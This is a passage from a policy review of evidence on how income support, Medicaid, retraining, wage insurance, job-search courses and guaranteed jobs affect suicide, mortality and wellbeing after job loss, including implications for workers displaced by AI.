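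Among adults with no more than a high-school education, a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage reduced non-drug suicides by 2.7 percent, and a 10 percent rise in the earned income tax credit reduced them by 3.0 percent. Dow and colleagues estimate that raising both by 10 percent would prevent more than 700 suicides a year. Neither policy clearly affected deaths from drugs or alcohol.

The timing supports the finding. Before the policies changed, suicides were not falling faster in the states that changed them than in other states, and the drop after a new tax credit came mainly in the following year, when families received the refunds. Suicides did not fall among college graduates, few of whom could benefit from either policy.

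The tax-credit result may depend on the statistical method. *State Earned Income Tax Credits and Firearm Suicides* found 4.3 percent fewer firearm suicides for each 10 percent increase in the credit, but only with a newer method that lets the effect differ between states and over time. The older method, close to the one Dow and colleagues used for their main estimates, did not show this reduction.

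### Larger disability payments, and getting them at all

Disability benefits go to people who are much closer to death. Of those who joined Social Security Disability Insurance between 2006 and 2010, 14 percent died within four years. The monthly payment depends on a worker's average past earnings. In 2020 it was

0.90 × the first $960 + 0.32 × the next $4,825 + 0.15 × anything above that

Someone who had earned an average of $960 a month received $864, and someone who had earned $1,060 received $896. Each $100 of earnings below the $960 threshold added $90 to the payment, but the next $100 added only $32. There is no other reason to expect health to change abruptly at that level of earnings, so if the relationship between past earnings and deaths bends there, the payment is the likely cause.

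In *Disability Insurance Income Saves Lives*, Gelber, Moore and colleagues (2022) looked for such bends among 3.6 million new recipients. For poorer recipients, an extra $1,000 a year lowered mortality by 18 to 35 deaths per 10,000 people a year. They found no effect at the upper threshold, where payments averaged $28,896. They estimated that saving a year of life cost $36,000 to $65,000.

Admission to the programme has more mixed effects than a larger payment. Judges hear appeals against refusals in rotation, and some approve far more claims than others. Black, French and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of disability insurance receipt on mortality*, used this near-random assignment and found that receiving benefits raised the ten-year death rate of borderline applicants by 2.8 percentage points but lowered it for sicker applicants.

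An early draft by Black, French and colleagues (2017) suggests that people who barely qualified for disability benefits lost more from giving up work than they gained from the money and health insurance. In 2007, fewer than one recipient in 100 left the programme because of higher earnings or better health. These findings are a reason for caution about moving displaced workers with milder health problems onto permanent disability benefits, as happened after many factory and mine closures.

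### Medicaid and deaths among poorer adults

Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for poor and disabled people, covers more than 70 million people, according to Tradeoffs' *New studies show how cutting Medicaid could be deadly* (2025). The Affordable Care Act of 2010 allowed states to extend it to many more low-income adults. Some states refused, so researchers can compare them with the states that extended it.

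*Medicaid and Mortality* (Miller, Johnson and Wherry, 2019) found that before Medicaid expansion, death rates among low-income adults approaching 65 moved in parallel in the states that later expanded and those that did not. After the expansion, yearly mortality fell by 0.132 percentage points, or 9.4 percent, in the expansion states. The Mercatus Center's *If Medicaid Expansion Saves Lives, We Still Don't Know How* accepts that this is one of the best studies of insurance and health, but cautions that readers can easily misinterpret it and cites newer evidence that casts doubt on such findings.

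The largest study, *Saved by Medicaid* (Wyse and Meyer 2023), has since found a fall in mortality too. Wyse and Meyer linked census and tax records for 37 million low-income adults and published their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a method because it gave a striking result. Expansion raised enrolment by 12 percentage points and lowered mortality by 2.5 percent. If the whole effect was among those who enrolled, their risk of dying fell by 2.5 / 0.12, or about 21 percent. NBER's *Medicaid’s Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* reports that the reduction grew in the years after expansion.

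Medicaid expansion saved about 27,400 lives from 2010 to 2022 and would have saved another 12,800 if every state had taken part, according to UChicago News' *New research shows Medicaid expansion reduced mortality low income adults*. Wyse and Meyer estimate that it cost $179,000 per year of life saved, several times the figure for disability payments.

Earlier health insurance experiments found little effect on mortality, perhaps because they were too small or too short. The 2017 draft by Black and colleagues describes one that gave new disability recipients Medicare immediately instead of after two years, with no clear effect on deaths. Benevit's *What Is the Impact of Health Insurance Coverage on Mortality?* (2023) describes a much larger experiment, in which Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin studied outreach to 8.9 million taxpayers. Gelber and colleagues estimate that its relative effect on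 mortality was close to that of an extra $1,000 in disability income.

### Why extra money often does nothing

However, Gelber and colleagues note that most studies in rich countries find that income has little or no effect on mortality in the general population. The Swedish lottery studies had mixed results on health. Chan and colleagues report that the vast majority of lottery winners keep working. In an American trial by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 lower-income adults received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. Stress fell at first among those who received $1,000, but the improvement faded, and their physical health did not improve.

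Extra income can also raise mortality. Dow and colleagues cite Evans and Moore's finding that deaths from substance abuse rise after people receive income. They also cite a study in which higher minimum wages led to more fatal alcohol-related crashes involving young drivers. Americans born shortly before 1917 received larger Social Security pensions than those born just after, but Snyder and Evans found that the group with larger pensions died at higher rates, perhaps because they worked less.

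These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the studies cover different people. An extra $1,000 matters more to a seriously ill person living on $10,000 a year than to a healthy lottery winner with a salary. The disability study found this pattern within a single programme, where the effect disappeared among better-off recipients.

Unemployment insurance replaces income that people were relying on to pay a mortgage or rent, whereas a windfall goes to people who haven't lost income. Benefits could therefore prevent some suicides in the months after a layoff, even if the same sum would have no measurable effect on someone with a steady job.

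Cash trials are also too small to show whether cash prevents suicides. At the suicide rate in the layoff study, about 15 a year per 100,000 people, fewer than one suicide would be expected among 1,000 people over three years, so a trial of that size could not detect a 3 percent fall. It can detect changes in stress or blood pressure, so its results are good evidence that cash alone does not make most people healthier, but they provide little evidence about rare deaths.

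Income payments can raise deaths just after payday and still lower the death rate over the year. Suppose a monthly payment causes two extra overdose deaths in its first week but prevents five deaths in the rest of the month, through food, medicine and less debt. Payday studies would find the two extra deaths, while a yearly study would find three fewer deaths per month overall. Smaller, more frequent payments might prevent some of the overdose deaths, though this would need testing.

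### What displaced office workers could claim

The policies with the best evidence mostly serve people with low incomes. The table shows how their rules apply to two Americans, one who loses a $100,000 office job and one who graduates and never finds steady work.

| Policy | Laid-off office worker | Graduate without a first job |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Qualifies, but the cap leaves most of the pay unreplaced | Usually gets nothing, because eligibility depends on past work |
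| Disability Insurance | Only if too ill to work; replaces about a third of pay | Usually gets nothing, for lack of a work record |
| Earned income tax credit | Nothing while out of work for the whole year; possibly something after taking a low-paid job | Nothing without earnings, and little without children |
| Minimum wage | Helps only if the next job is low-paid | Helps in a low-paid job |
| Medicaid | Possible in states that expanded it, once income is low enough | The same |

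In 2010 the maximum weekly unemployment benefit was $200 in Alabama and $721 in Massachusetts. These benefits would have replaced 10 percent of the office worker's $1,923 weekly pay in Alabama and 37 percent in Massachusetts. American benefits usually last less than six months, compared with one to two years in most rich countries. Short benefits suit workers whose old occupation is still hiring, which may not be true for workers displaced by AI.

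Raising the benefit cap is still the reform that best matches the evidence, and it would help office workers directly. Higher caps seem to save lives, probably among people who earned more or those close to them, because workers whose benefits are below the cap gain nothing when it rises.

These policies may also have less harm to prevent among college-educated workers. Displaced college-educated men in Brazil lost about as large a share of their pay as other displaced men, but showed no clear increase in hospital stays or deaths. They were only 7 percent of the men studied, so this is weak evidence. Clerical workers with little savings are more like the people in the tax credit and Medicaid studies.

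Most office workers in the United States get health insurance through an employer, so a laid-off worker can lose pay and coverage in the same month. The Medicaid studies measure what happens when poor adults gain insurance, so the 21 percent figure would be a poor guide to the danger for well-paid adults who lose it. Judging by the Danish and Finnish closures, insurance would prevent only part of the harm from job loss.

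People who never find a first job have the least protection. Medicaid is the only policy in the table that could help a healthy graduate with no earnings, but a law passed in 2025 will require most adults in the expansion group to show 80 hours a month of work, training or similar activity from 2027. Extending unemployment insurance to new graduates would fill part of the gap. None of the studies of benefits and health tested this, because they all cover people who had been employed.

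## Policies that bring people back to work

Getting back to their old pay seems to have protected displaced men in Pennsylvania, so policies that return people to comparable work could prevent deaths that benefits would not. Few researchers have tested this. Most evaluations of these policies measured jobs and pay, a few measured depression or wellbeing, and the main ones include no results on births.

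### Retraining workers who lost jobs to trade

America's largest retraining programme for displaced workers is Trade Adjustment Assistance, for people who lost their jobs to imports or to production moving abroad. It paid about $10,000 a year for two years of training, and about $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits while workers trained.

People who choose to retrain may be more determined than those who don't, or have worse prospects, so comparing the two groups could give a misleading estimate of what retraining does. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) instead uses differences between the government investigators who decide whether trade caused a layoff. Laid-off workers apply as a group, and some investigators approve more applications than others. Which investigator a group gets is close to random, as with the judges who hear disability appeals.

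Hyman used records on about 300,000 workers and found that those who took up the programme gave up about $10,000 in pay while training but earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years than similar workers. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. By the tenth year, however, the two groups were earning the same amount a year. The gains faded only in states with short training courses, and Hyman suspects that the skills went out of date.

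In areas with high unemployment, the programme made people about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. That is a large effect, given how few workers moved after the China shock. But the earnings gain was only about as large as the cost of two years' support, and Hyman estimates an annual return of 0 to 9.1 percent.

A 2012 evaluation by Peter Schochet and colleagues at Mathematica, a research firm, found little benefit from training. It compared trainees with other unemployed people who had similar recorded characteristics. Hyman's comparison is more convincing, partly because the Mathematica trainees finished their courses in the middle of the Great Recession, while many people in the comparison group had looked for work before it. But the Mathematica results also suggest that training helps little when few employers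 are hiring.

The programme also failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Workers hurt by trade turned more often to disability insurance, which seems to raise the death rate of people who barely qualify. If retraining kept some of them off disability benefits, it could have saved lives, but Hyman did not measure health. Congress let the programme stop accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

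### Topping up a lower wage

Workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead of training. If their new job paid less than their old one, the government paid up to half the difference for up to two years.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses records on 76,500 workers to compare people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which pulls some people out of work. To remove that effect, the paper subtracts the change at 50 among workers whose applications for trade aid were refused.

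Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, though the difference disappeared after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned about $68,600. They gained mostly by returning to work sooner. Eligibility did not lead them into worse jobs, which critics of wage insurance had feared, or into growing industries, which supporters had hoped for. Extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits more than covered the cost.

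*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia workers, suggests that training and wage insurance may have similar long-run effects on jobs and earnings. With wage insurance, workers reach similar outcomes without spending two years out of work.

Nobody has reported whether wage insurance affects health. A gain of $18,000 is about 26 percent of what the younger workers earned. If each 1 percent increase in pay reduced deaths by 0.5 percent, as in Pennsylvania, the death rate would fall by about 13 percent. Using Sullivan and von Wachter's more cautious estimate, it would fall by about 7 percent. Both figures are guesses, and the gain in earnings lasted only a few years.

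The programme worked about equally well at every level of education, which is encouraging for office workers. But it excluded people whose new job paid more than about $50,000 a year, so an accountant who went from $100,000 to $60,000 would not have qualified.

### A week of job-search training

The best evidence on mental health comes from the JOBS programme, a much cheaper policy developed at the University of Michigan. Groups of 12 to 22 unemployed people meet for five four-hour sessions in one week to practise looking for work and prepare for rejection.

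*Two Years After a Job Loss* (Vinokur, Schul and colleagues, 2000) followed 1,801 people who had lost a job about four weeks earlier on average. The researchers randomly chose 1,249 to invite to a job-search course and sent the others a booklet of advice. Two years later the invited group was more likely to be working, and worked longer hours, though not for higher hourly pay. They had fewer symptoms of depression, and fewer of them met a strict definition of a major depressive episode in the past year.

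These results compare everyone invited, including the 46 percent who never came, with everyone who wasn't. If the course did nothing for people who stayed away, its effect on those who attended was nearly twice the reported average. The trial excluded people who were already severely depressed, so it shows that the course can prevent depression but not that it can treat it. In the earlier Michigan trial, the invited group also had fewer depressive episodes two and a half years later, according to the Michigan Prevention Research Center's *The JOBS Project for the Unemployed*.

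Jukka Vuori, who co-wrote the two-year study, later helped test a Finnish version of the course, which also reduced distress, especially among people at risk of depression.

An English trial in 2017–18 was less successful. Knight, Lloyd and colleagues report in *Summary* that staff offered the course to 11,900 benefit claimants, but only 22 percent came to the first day. After a year, 23 percent of participants were in paid work, compared with 20 percent of similar people who had not been offered the course, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' mental health was better after six months, but by twelve months the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

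The English results are also harder to interpret because the evaluators compared people who attended with matched members of the control group, which loses some of the benefit of random assignment. The course did help people who began with high anxiety. After six months, 20 percent of them had paid work, compared with 10 percent of the comparison group. The evaluators tested many subgroups, and some will appear to benefit by chance. But this pattern is probably real, because the Michigan course also helped people with little confidence the most.

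The results may differ partly because of timing. The Michigan participants had just lost their jobs, as laid-off office workers would have, whereas the English course was for claimants who were struggling to find work or anxious about it.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Marienthal, near Vienna, was a factory town whose only large employer closed in the Great Depression. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues published a study of its unemployed residents in 1933. Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay: structure to the day, contact with others, status, activity and a shared purpose.

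In October 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a job to everyone who had been out of work for at least nine months and lived in the municipality that includes Marienthal. Most participants worked for a social enterprise on local projects, at no less than the union-negotiated minimum wage. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. The table compares the early starters with those still waiting, on scales from 0 to 1 where higher is better. Only about 20 people in each group answered the questions behind these scales.

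| Outcome | Already started | Still waiting | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | Yes |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Wellbeing | 0.73 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | Borderline |
| Structure to the day | 0.72 | 0.67 | No |
| Freedom from depression | 0.69 | 0.64 | No |
| Physical health | 0.83 | 0.76 | No |

The trial was too small to rule out an improvement in depression as large as the one in wellbeing. A year later, participants still had higher wellbeing and status than unemployed people in similar towns, though only about 30 percent of people surveyed in those towns responded.

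Long-term unemployment in the municipality almost disappeared, and short-term unemployment did not rise, so there was no sign that the guaranteed jobs displaced ordinary ones. Over three and a half years, participants spent 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people elsewhere. Public spending per person was 28 percent higher, at €1,092 a month compared with €850.

### Whether money or work does the good

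Participants in the Marienthal trial gained a job and about €390 a month on top of an average income of €888, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the work. Financial strain improved the most, which suggests that the money mattered a good deal.

A trial among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, which Kasy and Lehner cite, can separate the effect of work from the effect of income. Reshmaan Hussam and co-authors randomly gave some refugees paid work and others a similar amount of money without work. Paid work improved mental wellbeing, mainly among men, but money alone did not. About two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for no pay. This is strong evidence that work has value beyond income, but the refugees had few other ways to fill their time. Someone who can no longer pay a mortgage might get more relief from the money.

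In the Michigan trial, the course's effect on depression shrank only a little when Vinokur and colleagues adjusted for whether people had work at the end of the two years. Most of the benefit may have come from confidence or from having a plan, although employment at a single point is a crude measure of two years' work.

Chan and colleagues describe an Australian survey of unemployed people in which financial strain was the best predictor of poor wellbeing. Status, a structured day and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact did not. They report that older people seem to benefit from as little as an hour or two of volunteering a week. Healthier people are more likely to volunteer, so that finding needs more caution than the refugee trial's.

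The Civilian Conservation Corps employed young American men on environmental projects during the Great Depression. Anna Aizer and co-authors, whose study Chan and colleagues review, found that taking part lengthened men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 percent. In the short run it changed neither their pay nor their chance of working, so evaluators using the usual follow-up of a few years would have judged it a failure. The men also grew taller, which suggests that regular meals explain some of the benefit. Today's jobless graduates are mostly better fed, and would probably gain less from a similar programme.

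### Re-employment spending and suicide

Governments fund training, job-search help and subsidised jobs, known together as active labour market programmes. David Stuckler and co-authors (2009), in *The public health effect of economic crises and alternative policy responses*, found that unemployment and suicide were less closely linked in European countries when they spent more on these programmes. Each extra $10 of spending per person reduced the rise in suicides from a one-point increase in unemployment by 0.038 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.071.

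A follow-up study by Aaron Reeves and co-authors covered 24 European countries and found a smaller effect. According to the review *The Impact of Economic Recessions on Depression, Anxiety, and Trauma-Related Disorders*, a one-percentage-point rise in male unemployment raised male suicides by 0.94 percent, and each extra $10 spent per person reduced that increase by 0.026 percentage points. At that rate, an extra $100 per person would reduce the increase to 0.68 percent.

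The two studies cover many of the same countries, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The countries that spend most on these programmes also differ in other ways. In the follow-up, suicides rose less with unemployment where more people said they trusted others, and a one-point difference in trust mattered more than $10 of spending.

*The Role of Unemployment, Financial Hardship, and Economic Recession on Suicidal Behaviors* (Mathieu, Treloar and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier review that found only six studies of unemployment policy and suicide rates, all comparing countries or states rather than individuals. Three of the six found that unemployment benefits weakened the link between unemployment and suicide, but neither of the two European studies did. In Italy, re-employment spending seemed to help only men aged 45 to 54 in the central regions, which could easily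 be chance.

*Welfare policy and suicide* compared Japanese cities and found that monthly suicide rates fell by 2.69 percent in those that introduced personal support for people in financial difficulty, equivalent to about 763 fewer suicides a year nationwide. Employment training was strongly associated with the fall. The national rate was already falling, so the figure depends on how well the study separated the programme's effect from that trend.

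### Policies for places

Germany closed its last hard-coal mines in 2018 under a 2007 agreement between the federal government, the mining states, the coal company and the miners' union, which ruled out compulsory redundancies. Older miners could stop work early and receive payments until their pension began, and younger ones moved to the remaining pits or to other jobs.

This must have protected incomes better than the British closures did, but nobody seems to have established whether it also protected health. Evidence on early retirement is somewhat worrying. Austria let older workers in certain regions stop work up to three and a half years early. Andreas Kuhn and co-authors found that each year of early retirement raised the chance of dying before 67 by about 13 percent among men in manual jobs, but had no such effect on women. Chan and colleagues report that people who felt forced to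 retire had worse physical and mental health than those who chose to, so the right to refuse an early pension may matter as much as its size.

Governments can also pay employers to invest in declining regions. Chiara Criscuolo and co-authors studied British areas that became eligible for larger subsidies when European rules changed. Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by about 10 percent. The increase came only from small firms, while large firms took the money without hiring more. The study did not measure health, and new jobs don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones, as the China shock showed.

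Support for local services may be at least as important. *Government spending, recession, and suicide* found that suicides among middle-aged Japanese men were lower where local governments spent more, but only when unemployment was fairly high. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if public services reduce the harm to a town when employers leave.

### When the next job is shrinking too

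Most of these policies were designed for workers whose skills had lost value in one industry while other employers kept hiring. AI could make that situation less common.

| Policy | Health results so far | Does it depend on employers hiring? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Not measured | Yes, in an occupation chosen years ahead |
| Wage insurance | Not measured | Yes, but any occupation will do |
| Job-search course | Less depression in Michigan, fading gains in England | Yes |
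| Guaranteed job | Higher wellbeing, unclear effect on depression | No |
| Early retirement | More deaths among Austrian men | No |
| Regional subsidies | Not measured | Yes, though the subsidy encourages it |

Retraining is the most exposed to this problem because the costs come first. Suppose a course costs a worker $10,000 in lost pay, then raises yearly earnings by $15,000, a gain that shrinks steadily to zero over eight years. The worker is $50,000 ahead, as in Hyman's study. If the skill loses its value in four years instead, the worker is only $20,000 ahead, and the government has spent about $50,000. Shorter courses would cost less, but those were the ones whose gains faded.

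Wage insurance doesn't require anyone to predict which occupations will last. Its main weakness is that two years of payments would not make up for a permanent fall in a profession's pay. Hyman and colleagues also warn that their estimates might not hold if the programme covered a much larger share of displaced workers, who would then compete for the same jobs. Competition also limits job-search help. In a large French trial by Bruno Crépon and co-authors, cited by Kasy and Lehner, job counselling helped participants partly at the expense of other job seekers.

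A job guarantee would still work if employers stopped hiring, but evidence from 62 people in one small municipality is a weak basis for a national programme. Chan and colleagues note that in the Gulf states, where public jobs were secure and well paid, many young people stayed unemployed while they waited for one. A guaranteed job at the minimum wage would be less tempting, but it would also replace much less of an office worker's old salary.

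Policy aimed at AI has so far done more to count and plan for displacement than to compensate for it. Since 2025, New York State has asked employers that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. The federal AI Action Plan, published the same year, recommended using existing funds to retrain workers displaced by AI. Neither measure was designed to track workers' health.

The Century Foundation, an American think tank, has proposed extending trade aid to people who lose jobs to technology. The Labor Department would keep a list of affected occupations, so nobody would have to prove that a particular machine or program replaced a particular worker. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth stresses helping people quickly, which is consistent with the Michigan trial, where the course began within weeks of the layoff. But both proposals are for people who have lost a job, and a graduate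 who was never hired has no layoff to report or old wage to insure. Of the policies tested so far, the Conservation Corps is the closest to what that graduate would need.
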